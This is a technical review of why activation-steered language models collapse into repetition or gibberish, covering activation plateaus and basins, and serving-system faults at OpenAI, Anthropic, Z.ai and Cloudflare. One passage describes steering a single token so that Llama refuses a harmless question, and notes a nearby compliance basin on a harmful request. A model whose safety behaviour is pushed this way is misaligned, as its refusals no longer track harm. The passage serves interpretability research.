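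The range of strengths that works may shrink as models get larger. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal test on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author subtracted the activation for "hawk" from the activation for "owl" in the same sentence, then steered models with the resulting vector while asking them what kind of bird a caracara is (a falcon). Smaller models began to answer "owl" at some strengths, while larger ones became incoherent before they did so. This is weak evidence because the vector came from a single pair and the test covered only a few questions. Well-known facts may also be unusually hard to override.

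Sometimes no steering strength is useful. Hao and colleagues also wrote 540 realistic questions unlike those used to make the vectors. Steering did not obviously change the traits shown in the answers to these questions, but strong steering still made the answers less coherent.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the rise and fall mathematically for a simplified model that has no normalisation and has learned its training data perfectly. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after texts that show the trait, minus its average after texts that don't. If $p(z)$ is the token's probability without steering, the steered probability is

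$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average. But the average itself rises with $\alpha$, so most tokens that gain at first lose later. Here is an example with three tokens and a vector for joy:

| Strength | "the" ($M=0$) | "glad" ($M=1$) | "ecstatic" ($M=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
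| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |

When a model is steered toward joy at a strength of 2, it talks about joy but can still use a variety of words. At 5, it almost always picks the token that best matches the trait, even over other fitting words such as "glad".

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for individual tokens in eleven real models, though a few tokens kept rising. They also proved that, in the simplified model, the loss in prediction quality grows with the square of the steering strength when the strength is small. Doubling a small strength makes the loss about four times as large, which helps explain why a vector can seem harmless and then suddenly ruin the text as the strength increases.

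A careless evaluation can miss the collapse. In one test, a second model judged whether the output expressed the trait. It was instructed to accept any related word, even if the text made no sense, so a page of "ecstatic ecstatic ecstatic" would count as a success.

### Repetition and truncation

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) systematically studies these failures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers steered the model with average-difference vectors for seven behaviours relevant to alignment and let it answer freely. They sorted the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse, where the output breaks off, and set a numerical criterion for each.

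Models often collapsed abruptly, and steering some behaviours caused collapse more readily than steering others. For a given behaviour, steering in one direction could be more likely to cause collapse than steering in the opposite direction, so strength alone doesn't determine when a model collapses. Steering only the early tokens of an answer reduced collapse and kept the wanted effect. Brief steering can be enough because an answer tends to continue as it began, as Nie and colleagues saw when they replaced a single wrong-language token.

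In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries, and also found that high strengths consistently led to repetition. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) measures collapse in steered agents that work in a command line. Its judge counts an output as collapsed only if it repeats a sentence or phrase at least three times almost word for word, or stops mid-sentence and never recovers. Incoherence alone doesn't count, so the measured rate leaves out outputs that are a jumble of unrepeated words.

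### Why an overdose can repeat

One explanation for the repetition follows from normalisation. Suppose the software adds $\alpha v$ at every position in one layer. At the end of the network, the residual stream is

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $h$ is the stream before the push and $R(\alpha)$ is everything that the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input first. However strong the push, the input has about the same length, so $R(\alpha)$ can't grow beyond a fixed limit.

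The final normalisation removes the overall length. We can therefore divide the whole sum by $\alpha$ without changing the result:

$$\mathrm{Norm}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big) = \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(v + \frac{h + R(\alpha)}{\alpha}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \mathrm{Norm}(v)$$

Steering adds a vector $\alpha v$ to the hidden state, which holds all the model's information about the text. As $\alpha$ grows, the original state's share of the sum shrinks to zero, and the logits approach $W\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$, where $W$ is the unembedding matrix. This limit is the same for every prompt and at every step. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the limit for standard transformers.

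In a small example of the context fading, the first coordinate of the hidden state represents the topic and the second represents joy. A prompt about breakfast gives the state (4, 0), and one about history gives (−4, 0). Steering adds to the second coordinate, and normalisation then restores the length to 4. The output vectors are (1, 0) for "tea", (−1, 0) for "war", (0.2, 1) for "happy" and (−0.2, 0.9) for "joyful".

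| Push | Top token after the breakfast prompt | Top token after the history prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "tea", 95% | "war", 95% |
| 4 | "happy", 55% | "joyful", 46% |
| 40 | "happy", 62% | "happy", 55% |

With a push of 4, the model writes about joy, but the prompt still affects which word it uses. With a push of 40, "happy" has the highest logit regardless of the prompt. Adding "happy" to the text hardly changes the logits, so greedy decoding picks "happy" again.

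With sampling, the model would instead keep drawing at random from the same few words. At a push of 40, "joyful" still has a probability of 36 to 43 percent, and no stronger push will eliminate it, because normalisation limits how far apart the logits can get. Steering too hard can therefore produce either a loop or a jumble of related words, depending on the decoding rule.

The measurements fit this account at very high strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that prediction quality stopped getting worse above a certain strength, as expected once the output no longer depends on the text. At a strength of 200, the ten most probable tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" when steering towards joy, and "murderous" and "horrifying" when steering towards evil. Finlayson and colleagues found a related effect in models that normalise what each layer adds: when given activations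 of very large magnitude, a group of layers did little more than add a constant.

The argument also suggests why steering in opposite directions has different effects. A strong negative push leads to $\mathrm{Norm}(-v)$, which favours different tokens. If the favoured token is the one that ends the text, the output would stop early instead of repeating, which might explain some truncation. In some of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' tests, the top token at certain strengths was a dash or a full stop, although the vector represented something else. None of these studies has tested whether $\mathrm{Norm}(v)$ predicts which kind of collapse occurs.

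There are several conditions under which the argument fails:

- **The push may be too small.** At a relative strength of 1, the original stream still counts for as much as the vector, and the later layers add more information about the text.
- **The software may steer only some positions.** Once it stops, new tokens get no push of their own, and steering affects them only through attention to earlier tokens. This fits the finding that early-token steering causes less collapse.
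- **Some tokens may resist the push.** The massive activations at the first token can be far larger than an ordinary steering vector, so the direction of the stream there may hardly change.

If the logits didn't depend on the text, greedy decoding could repeat only a single token. A model that repeats a whole sentence must still be using context to choose each word, so the repetition probably comes from the same copying that produces ordinary repetition loops. Steering reduces the choice of words, which makes an early repeat more likely. Srivastav's late-layer pushes also ended in repetition, but those results don't show whether the cause was copying or logits that no longer depended on the text.

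### Plateaus around ordinary activations

Small pushes do little harm partly because the later layers absorb them. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, the angle produced by a perpendicular push of 84 percent of the activation's length. When they started from a randomly generated vector instead, the output changed immediately. They called the region around real activations where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

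Janiak and colleagues linked plateaus to meaning. Changing the last word of "The house at the end of the street was very" to "in" moved the activations to a separate plateau. The output changed steadily between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", as if both lay on one plateau. Models with random weights showed no plateaus, so the plateaus come from training and not from the architecture alone. Gemma was an exception among the trained model families they tried and did not show plateaus, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found them in Gemma-2-9B with a different method.

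Normalisation explains the limit reached when a model is steered too hard, but it doesn't seem to explain the plateaus. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large with its normalisation layers removed, and the curves were almost identical. But that version began as an ordinary GPT-2, so a model that never had normalisation might behave differently.

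Plateaus might be a sign of error correction, in which later layers remove noise. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers partly counteract the previous layer's output in five of seven major families of open models. The correction occurred at nearly all tokens and was strongest on punctuation and numbers. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. But plateaus could have a simpler cause. Similar texts usually have similar continuations, so any model that predicts well has to ignore many small differences between activations, whether or not it has a mechanism for correcting errors.

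### Testing for error correction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to distinguish between these explanations. They started from superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The directions for these features can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces slight false signals along many others. A model that computes with such features should filter out weak signals along many of them but respond to a strong signal along one.

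They tested this with pairs of directions. They rotated activations in an early layer toward one direction, toward the other and toward blends of the two, and recorded the angle at which a late layer's activations had changed by a set amount. They modelled the response to a push $u$ as a function of

$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i\cdot u|^{p}$$

where $f_i$ are the directions and $w_i$ their sensitivities. If $p$ is 2, a blend breaks the plateau as easily as either direction alone, after allowing for their different sensitivities. If $p$ is above 2, the blend needs a larger push. A $p$ of 2 also can't favour more directions than the stream has dimensions, which superposition would require.

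These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between contrasting texts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Average difference between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
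| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The comparison with random texts is the most important. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported that pushes toward other real activations broke the plateau sooner than random pushes, but Heimersheim later became less confident in that result because of problems with the baseline. Differences between random texts are a much better baseline because they vary in the same way as real activations but have no shared meaning.

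The effect is small, however. For two equally sensitive directions and a $p$ of 2.3, the median for contrasting texts, an even blend needs a push only about 5 percent larger than either direction alone:

$$2^{\,1/2-1/p} = 2^{\,0.065} \approx 1.05$$

The true effect may be larger if the measured directions only roughly match the model's features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But a direction with a high $p$ isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary tests, a search for directions with the highest $p$ found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

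Differences in overall sensitivity were much larger. By one measure of the change in output, the most responsive directions had up to 70 times the effect of the least responsive. This may also be why some behaviours collapse sooner than others at the same strength.

### Probing the space with circles

In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues, a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire, mapped the areas around and between activations. They compared natural activations, taken from random positions in web text and The Pile, with three kinds of synthetic ones:

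- **Norm-matched activations** point in random directions and have realistic lengths.
- **Shuffled activations** take each entry from a different natural activation.
- **Gaussian activations** come from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. They are the hardest to tell from natural activations.

To explore the space around an activation $x$, the researchers moved along a circle that passes through it and is centred on the origin:

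$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\,(\hat x\cos\theta + u\sin\theta)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the direction of $x$, and $u$ is a perpendicular direction. Every point on the circle has the same length, so only the direction changes. Each point goes through one or more layers. Norm growth is the measured length of the output divided by the length of the input, and speed is how fast the output moves as $\theta$ changes. The layers squeeze neighbouring points together where the speed is low and push them apart where it is high.

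Natural activations lay in regions of modest norm growth surrounded by regions of high growth, often at a small peak in growth within the low-growth region. Shuffled and Gaussian activations also fell in the low-growth region but usually not at a peak, and at many layers their norms shrank. This is surprising because an activation shrinks only if the layers add a vector that points against it, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions.

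Norm growth alone was often enough to tell natural activations from Gaussian ones. Each score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen natural activation ranks above a randomly chosen Gaussian one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | First layer | Layer 16 | Best layer tested | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.851 | 0.963 | 0.983 | 0.555 |
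| OLMo 3 7B | 0.618 | 0.947 | 0.997 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.765 | 0.690 | 0.965 | 0.478 |

The best scores are impressive, but they come from the most favourable layer in each model. In Qwen3 8B, layer 16 separated the two kinds only moderately well, and the last layer did no better than chance.

Speed also distinguished natural from synthetic activations when measured on a circle through two of them. A zone of high speed usually lay between two natural activations, so each had its own basin, while two synthetic activations mostly shared one. The height of this barrier separated natural from Gaussian pairs with scores of 0.938 to 0.984. Around a single activation, natural and synthetic cases looked alike. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) had found a similar difference in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, where activations built from sparse autoencoder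 features lacked the plateaus of real ones.

Finlayson and colleagues found evidence for error correction by inserting synthetic activations into a model and following them through later layers. The activations' norm growth gradually approached that of natural activations. In Llama, norm-matched activations moved into a low-growth area almost immediately, and shuffled ones eventually reached a small peak like those of natural activations. The researchers conclude that later layers move unnatural activations toward natural regions.

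That reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Similar norm growth shows that the layers treat the two kinds of activation similarly, but the synthetic ones may still not represent sensible text. A synthetic activation also has no original text to recover, so the experiment can't show whether a disturbed activation returns to what it would have been without the disturbance.

### Steering from one basin to another

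If activations lie in separate basins, steering may work by moving them from one to another. Finlayson and colleagues first looked at refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, taking the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests as the refusal direction. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", many of its activations had a second, shallower basin nearby in the refusal direction. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, the activations lay in the refusal basin, and the shallower basin was in the direction of compliance.

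The researchers then asked about the sky again and steered only the first token of the answer, far enough to reach the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin without further steering. The text itself was probably part of the cause, since a model is likely to continue a refusal that has already started. The researchers show this for example prompts and don't report how often it works.

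They also mapped English, Chinese and Greek in Llama by averaging the activations for Wikipedia articles in each language. In the samples shown, each language had its own basin, and the English one was the largest. This fits the finding that random pushes in some Qwen models moved the output toward English, since a random push is more likely to land in a larger basin. However, the two studies used different models.

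English activations start from different places, so steering with a fixed strength can leave them short of the Chinese basin or push them past it. The researchers adjusted the strength for each token. They measured the speed along the steering direction and pushed the activation to the lowest point of the next basin, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin was in the opposite direction, which often meant the output was already Chinese, they didn't steer.

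The experiment compared this method with fixed strengths on 10,000 tokens each of English Wikipedia and other web text. The table shows the model's next tokens under greedy decoding. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

| Strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other text | Non-Chinese, other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
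| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adjusted to land in the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen with hindsight | 79.1% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

On other web text, aiming for the basin closed about 41 percent of the gap between the result at the fixed strength and the best possible result, compared with only about 9 percent on Wikipedia, where the fixed strength had been tuned. The basins are therefore useful for deciding how far to push, especially on text that wasn't used for tuning.

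The experiment doesn't establish that landing in a basin is what matters, because the new method also chose a different strength for each token, while the tuned strength was the same for every token. A fairer comparison would include another method that varies the strength, for example in proportion to the activation's length. The test also checked only the script of one next token at a time, so it doesn't show whether the steered text made sense or eventually collapsed.

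### Is collapse itself a basin?

Finlayson and colleagues didn't test whether collapsed output is another basin, one a model falls into when the push is too strong. They never applied their probes to activations from repeating or broken-off text, and they use basins to explain how a model recovers from moderate pushes.

Strong steering also makes the activation much longer, which the probes don't capture because every point on a circle has the same length. By the normalisation argument, there is a fixed limit to what the later layers can add, so they cannot correct a strong enough push. Recovery can therefore fail even if there is no basin for collapsed text.

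Continuous steering makes it harder to tell whether a collapsed model has reached an attractor. If steering adds the same vector at every token, the model may keep repeating only because the steering continues, whereas an attractor should hold the model after the steering ends. The better test is to steer until the output collapses, switch the steering off and see whether the repetition continues. If it does, researchers should also delete the repeated text from the context, because copying could sustain the loop without an attractor in the activations. The benefit of steering only early tokens suggests that many collapses need continued steering. Some larger models even recover mid-answer while they are still being steered.

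## Garbled text from serving faults at OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai

The software that runs a model can disturb it by accident, whereas steering does so on purpose. Users may then see gibberish even though the model's weights are sound. OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai have each explained such an incident. Judging by their accounts, the faults behind the garbled text at OpenAI and Anthropic affected the choice of tokens and left the model's stored state intact, while the fault at Z.ai changed that state by affecting the KV cache.

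### ChatGPT's nonsense of 20 February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer some users with nonsensical strings of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an optimisation introduced that day. The kernels (small programs that do the model's arithmetic) gave incorrect results on some configurations of graphics processors. Software represents each token as a number, and these errors led the model to choose "slightly wrong numbers".

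OpenAI announced an investigation at 11:40 p.m. and had identified the problem by 11:47. It then rolled out a fix, and at 7:14 the next morning it reported that ChatGPT was operating normally. The incident lasted at least seven and a half hours, since the bug was already active before the first notice.

OpenAI doesn't explain what "slightly wrong" means. Taken literally, it could mean that the software sometimes returns a token number close to the right one. If "river" were token 4,217 and "tax" were token 4,218, a number one too high would turn "The boat sailed down the river" into "The boat sailed down the tax". Byte-pair encoding usually numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so neighbouring tokens tend to be about equally common but unrelated in meaning. The output would be ordinary words in a senseless order, which fits OpenAI's description. But the phrase may be a simplification,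 and errors in the logits could produce similar text.

### Foreign scripts without an attractor

A different fault in the same step could put foreign characters into the text. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is partway through an answer in English and gives nearly all the probability to a few dozen English tokens. A bug makes the sampler ignore the probabilities 1 percent of the time and pick any token in the vocabulary with equal chance. A 500-token answer would then contain, on average, five tokens picked this way.

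| Script | Tokens in the vocabulary | Average number of stray tokens | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 60,000 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Chinese | 20,000 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Cyrillic | 12,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Thai | 3,000 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Others | 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |

Chinese is the most common foreign script here only because it has the most tokens in the vocabulary after Latin. If the vocabulary had half as many Chinese tokens, about half as many would appear in the answers. The network is working normally before every stray token, and its own probabilities still favour English. Someone who collected thousands of these answers might wrongly conclude that something in the network attracts the model to Chinese, because Chinese would be the most common foreign script whatever the prompt.

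A sampler that drew from the unlikely tokens in proportion to their probabilities would produce a different mixture of scripts. In an English sentence, the model might assign a French word a higher probability than a Thai one, so the scripts would depend on the text as well as the vocabulary.

After a stray token in another language, the surrounding English should usually lead the model to continue in English, but sometimes the answer may stay in the new language, as in the language confusion described earlier. A sampling fault can therefore start a failure that continues without the fault.

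### Thai and Chinese characters from Claude

In August 2025, Claude began inserting Thai and Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts. Three separate faults overlapped at the time, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Models | Began | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Routing fix on 4 September, complete on most platforms by 16 September |
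| Very unlikely tokens received a high probability | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Change undone on 2 September |
| The most probable token dropped out | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | Change undone on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The foreign characters came from the second fault, a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. The fault affected the two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Top-p sampling doesn't protect against this kind of error, because it relies on the same wrong probabilities. Anthropic undid the change and added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

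The same fault also produced obvious syntax errors in code, as we would expect if the wrong tokens came from all over the vocabulary. In the invented example, three in five stray tokens are in Latin script, so foreign characters may have been only the most noticeable part of the damage. Anthropic doesn't report how often each script appeared, so we can't compare the mixture with Claude's vocabulary. It also doesn't establish that the hidden state was normal, since an optimisation could have corrupted an earlier calculation.

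One of Anthropic's examples is a complete Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. If the greeting is a single token in Claude's vocabulary, one wrong choice is enough to produce it. If it takes several tokens, random draws would almost never spell it correctly, so the fault probably produced the first token and Claude completed the word.

The third fault dates back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so software has to compare token probabilities across many chips. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. For example, a probability of 0.701 rounds to 0.699 in the 16-bit format Anthropic uses. If one operation records the maximum as 0.701 and another keeps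 only tokens with at least that probability, it drops the most probable token because its rounded value is too low.

Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because a rewrite of the sampling code seemed to have fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and for some batch sizes and model configurations the method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

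A model can lose its most likely token without producing strange characters. For example, after "2 + 2 =" a model might give "4" a probability of 97 percent, "four" 2 percent and "5" 1 percent. If "4" is removed, "four" rises to 67 percent and "5" to 33 percent. The answer is then wrong a third of the time but still looks ordinary.

Anthropic's usual tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Recovery is easier when only one token is wrong. The third fault was also hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

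The timing of the complaints was also misleading. The routing fault affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at the start, but reports rose sharply on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

### A corrupted cache at Z.ai

Users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), reported garbled output, repetition and rare characters when they used it as a coding agent. Z.ai explained the faults in a blog post, *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving*. The Chinese version is dated 30 April 2026 in traeai's *Scaling Pain* (2026). *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a news summary of the post, reports that the investigation took weeks but gives no dates for when the failures began or ended.

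The failures did not appear in ordinary tests. The engineers reproduced them only by imitating the live service and raising the load, which suggested that the fault was in the serving software, not the model.

Z.ai splits the work between two groups of machines. One handles prefill, in which the model reads the prompt and computes its keys and values. The other handles decoding, in which the model generates the answer. The prefill machines write the keys and values directly into the memory of the decoding machines. The main bug was a race between that writing and the reuse of memory:

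1. Request A reserves space in the cache of a decoding machine, and a prefill machine starts preparing its data.
2. Request A stops early, and the decoding machine frees the space.
3. Request B receives the same space and stores its own keys and values there.
4. A late write from request A arrives and overwrites some of them.
5. The model continues request B using data from both.

The fix added a confirmation step. When a request stops, the decoding machine now notifies the prefill machine, which confirms that no writes have started or that all of them have finished. Another request can use the space only after this confirmation.

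A second bug let the model start reading cached data before the software had finished moving it back into GPU memory for a request. Z.ai added a synchronisation point that makes the calculation wait for the data.

The failure rates in the summary are inconsistent. Z.ai saw 3 to 5 failures per 10,000 requests in its load tests, or 0.03 to 0.05 percent, but the fix for the main bug supposedly lowered the rate from over 0.001 percent to below 0.0003 percent. The heavier load in the tests could explain some of the difference. The percent signs may also be a mistake, since 0.001 and 0.0003 as plain fractions are 10 and 3 per 10,000, close to the rate in the tests. Either way, the rate fell by more than 70 percent. On 100 million calls a day, a rate of 0.001 percent would mean 1,000 failures, while 10 per 10,000 would mean 100,000.

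### Why a bad cache does more damage than a bad token

When a sampler picks a wrong token, the model computes correct keys and values for it, so the cache accurately records text that contains an error. After a late write to the cache, the visible text is correct, but the model reads cache contents that don't match it.

For example, suppose an attention head divides its weight equally between two earlier tokens, with values of (4, 0) and (2, 0). Its output is (3, 0). If a late write replaces the first value with (−4, 0), the output becomes (−1, 0). The error recurs at every later token that attends to the same position, and it may make the model generate wrong tokens. A wrong key can also shift the attention weights, so the head reads from the wrong token.

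Small errors throughout the cache do much less harm. *Smaller, faster, safer*, from the internet services company Cloudflare, describes storing the cache of the model Kimi K2.6 with 8 bits per value instead of 16. This format can change a typical value by up to about 6 percent, but the model's scores on five public tests changed by no more than one point, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 94.24 to 94.09 percent.

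Activation plateaus may explain part of this tolerance, but later layers are less likely to correct a late write. Keys and values from another request are normal for a different text, so pulling activations toward normal ones wouldn't restore the original request.

A faulty cache can explain the garbled text without an attractor. The cache could be wrong in a different way each time, and the output would stay wrong as long as the model kept reading it. The repetition is harder to interpret. Damaged attention may have started an ordinary repetition loop, which copying could then sustain even if the rest of the cache was correct. Z.ai could have tested this by rebuilding the cache from the visible text partway through a loop and checking whether the repetition continued.

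### Speculative decoding as an alarm

To detect these failures, Z.ai used measurements from speculative decoding, a method for generating text faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together. When the large model rejects a token, it supplies a replacement, and the software discards the rest of the draft (vLLM, 2026).

Under a common acceptance rule, the chance of accepting a draft token measures how closely the two models agree. If the draft model gives token $x$ a probability of $q(x)$ and the large model gives it $p(x)$, the software accepts $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. Averaged over the draft model's choices, the acceptance probability is

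$$\beta = \sum_x \min\big(p(x),\, q(x)\big)$$

If the large model assigns two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the draft model assigns each 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. It is 1 when the two models' probabilities are identical and 0 when they have no likely tokens in common.

Serving software often reports the accepted length, the average number of tokens that each round adds to the text. If $\beta$ is the same at every position and each draft has $k$ tokens, the accepted length is

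$$L = 1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \dots + \beta^k$$

The 1 stands for the token that the large model always supplies. SGLang, another serving program, suggests three drafting steps for GLM-5. With $k = 3$, the accepted length ranges from 1 to 4:

| $\beta$ | Accepted length | Share of draft tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 1.40 | 13% |
| 0.80 | 2.95 | 65% |
| 0.98 | 3.88 | 96% |

Z.ai found that garbled text and rare characters coincided with a very low accepted length, and repetition coincided with a very high one. Its monitor stops an answer if the accepted length is below 1.4 after more than 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate is above 0.96. If Z.ai's settings and definitions match those in the table, the two thresholds correspond to the first and last rows.

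Normal text falls well between them. AQ-MedAI's *GLM-5.1-Eagle3* reports accepted lengths of 2.86 to 3.41 for the draft model built into GLM-5.1, depending on the task. The figure for GLM-5 is 2.76 on a private set of prompts, according to dimensionstp, a Korean summary of the model's technical report.

The summary links low acceptance to a mismatch in the KV cache. When the large model reads the wrong data, the draft model can't easily predict its output, so the software rejects most of the draft model's proposals. In a repetition loop, the next token is nearly certain and easy to copy, so both models predict it and acceptance is high. Both unusually low and unusually high acceptance can therefore signal a failure. Measuring acceptance adds almost no computation, because the software already compares the two models at every step. The minimum of 128 tokens prevents a few early rejections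 from triggering the alarm.

The thresholds don't transfer easily to other systems. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, reports that accepted lengths for the later GLM-5.2 frequently reached 5 or more, so the normal range differs between models. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Speculative Decoding* warns that serving programs calculate acceptance rates differently. Some healthy text, such as a long table of zeros in a program, is also as predictable as a loop. The summary doesn't report how often the monitor stopped healthy answers, which matters because real failures are so rare.

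### Fluent answers from the wrong cache

Wrong cache contents sometimes put text from other customers' requests into an answer instead of gibberish. This happened in 155 answers from GLM-5.3 on Workers AI, Cloudflare's model hosting service, between 27 August and 9 September 2026. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang.

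According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), the service accepted texts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the difference and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang did mark them as rejected and replaced each with a one-token placeholder. But a later check tested only whether each request had finished, so the rejected requests continued.

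According to Cornelißen (2026), *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, the prefill machine then wrote a single page of cache, while the decoding machine read all the pages it had reserved for the long prompt. Serving software usually overwrites old pages without erasing them, so the remaining pages still held keys and values from earlier requests. The model read them as if they were part of the prompt and wrote a fluent answer.

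The answers were probably fluent because the leftover pages held long, intact stretches of real text. At Z.ai, a late write could mix two requests in the same stretch of cache. But the same SGLang bug can apparently produce both fluent answers and nonsense. Another user had reported it on 6 July 2026 as nonsense output, and nobody recognised it as a possible data leak. Which symptom appears may depend on what the reused memory contained, though neither Digital Matters nor Cornelißen describes testing this.

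Cloudflare's pre-launch tests checked that the service returned success codes and streamed text, but not whether the answers were right. Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak on 8 September. The next day, Cloudflare declared an incident, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes, took the model offline for customers, and restored it with a corrected configuration and a patched SGLang. The prefill cache can now hold about 2.04 million tokens, and new checks compare its size with the maximum text length before a model goes live.

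By early August, Cloudflare had developed a check on which request owns each cache page, but it would probably have missed this fault. Each page carries a tag that changes whenever the software assigns the page to another request. Before decoding, the software compares the tags with the ones the request should have, and stops the request if they differ. In tests, this reduced speed by less than 1 percent. In this fault, the pages belonged to the long request, so their tags should have matched even though the prefill machine had never filled them.

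Z.ai's monitor might have missed it too, since a draft model can often predict fluent text well. A more direct check is to compare the cache's contents before and after the transfer. Cornelißen reports that SGLang can optionally verify a checksum, a short number computed from the transferred data, before the model uses the cache. The option is off by default because of its overhead and doesn't yet support every model design.

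## Whether the symptom reveals the cause

Z.ai's engineers could not locate their cache fault from the garbled answers alone. They reproduced it only by imitating the live service and raising the load. In the other failures, too, the symptom is not enough to identify the cause, as the table comparing all seven cases shows. Its last column covers the main test for an attractor, which is whether the model returns to the same state after a disturbance.

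| Case | Disturbance | Visible symptom | Internal sign | Return to the same state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loops | Greedy decoding | A phrase repeats | Entropy near zero; induction heads promote the loop's next token | Many starts led to one token in 8 of 17 models, but only with two tokens of context and no prompt |
| Circular reasoning | A step the model can't find or a fact it doesn't know | A sentence or idea repeats | Nearly identical activations in successive cycles | Not shown for reasoning loops, which one inserted sentence usually ended; paraphrasing cycles survived small edits |
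| Massive activations | A deleted weight, or one word repeated hundreds of times | Gibberish, or a switch to unrelated text | Massive activations missing, or present at the wrong tokens | Not tested |
| Glitch tokens | An input token almost absent from training | A wrong word or an unrelated reply | High entropy when the model tries to repeat the token | Not tested |
| Language confusion | Often none; sometimes a push along the language axis | The wrong language or script | The intended language fails to overtake English in the last layers | Not tested; replacing one token often corrected the answer |
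| Steering too hard | A large vector added to the residual stream | Repetition, an early stop or gibberish | In theory, a stream that points along the added vector | Not tested for collapsed text; indirect evidence of recovery from smaller disturbances |
| Serving faults | Wrong token choices or wrong cache contents | Stray characters, garbled text, repetition or another customer's text | Very low or very high acceptance of draft tokens | Not tested, and not needed to explain garbled text |

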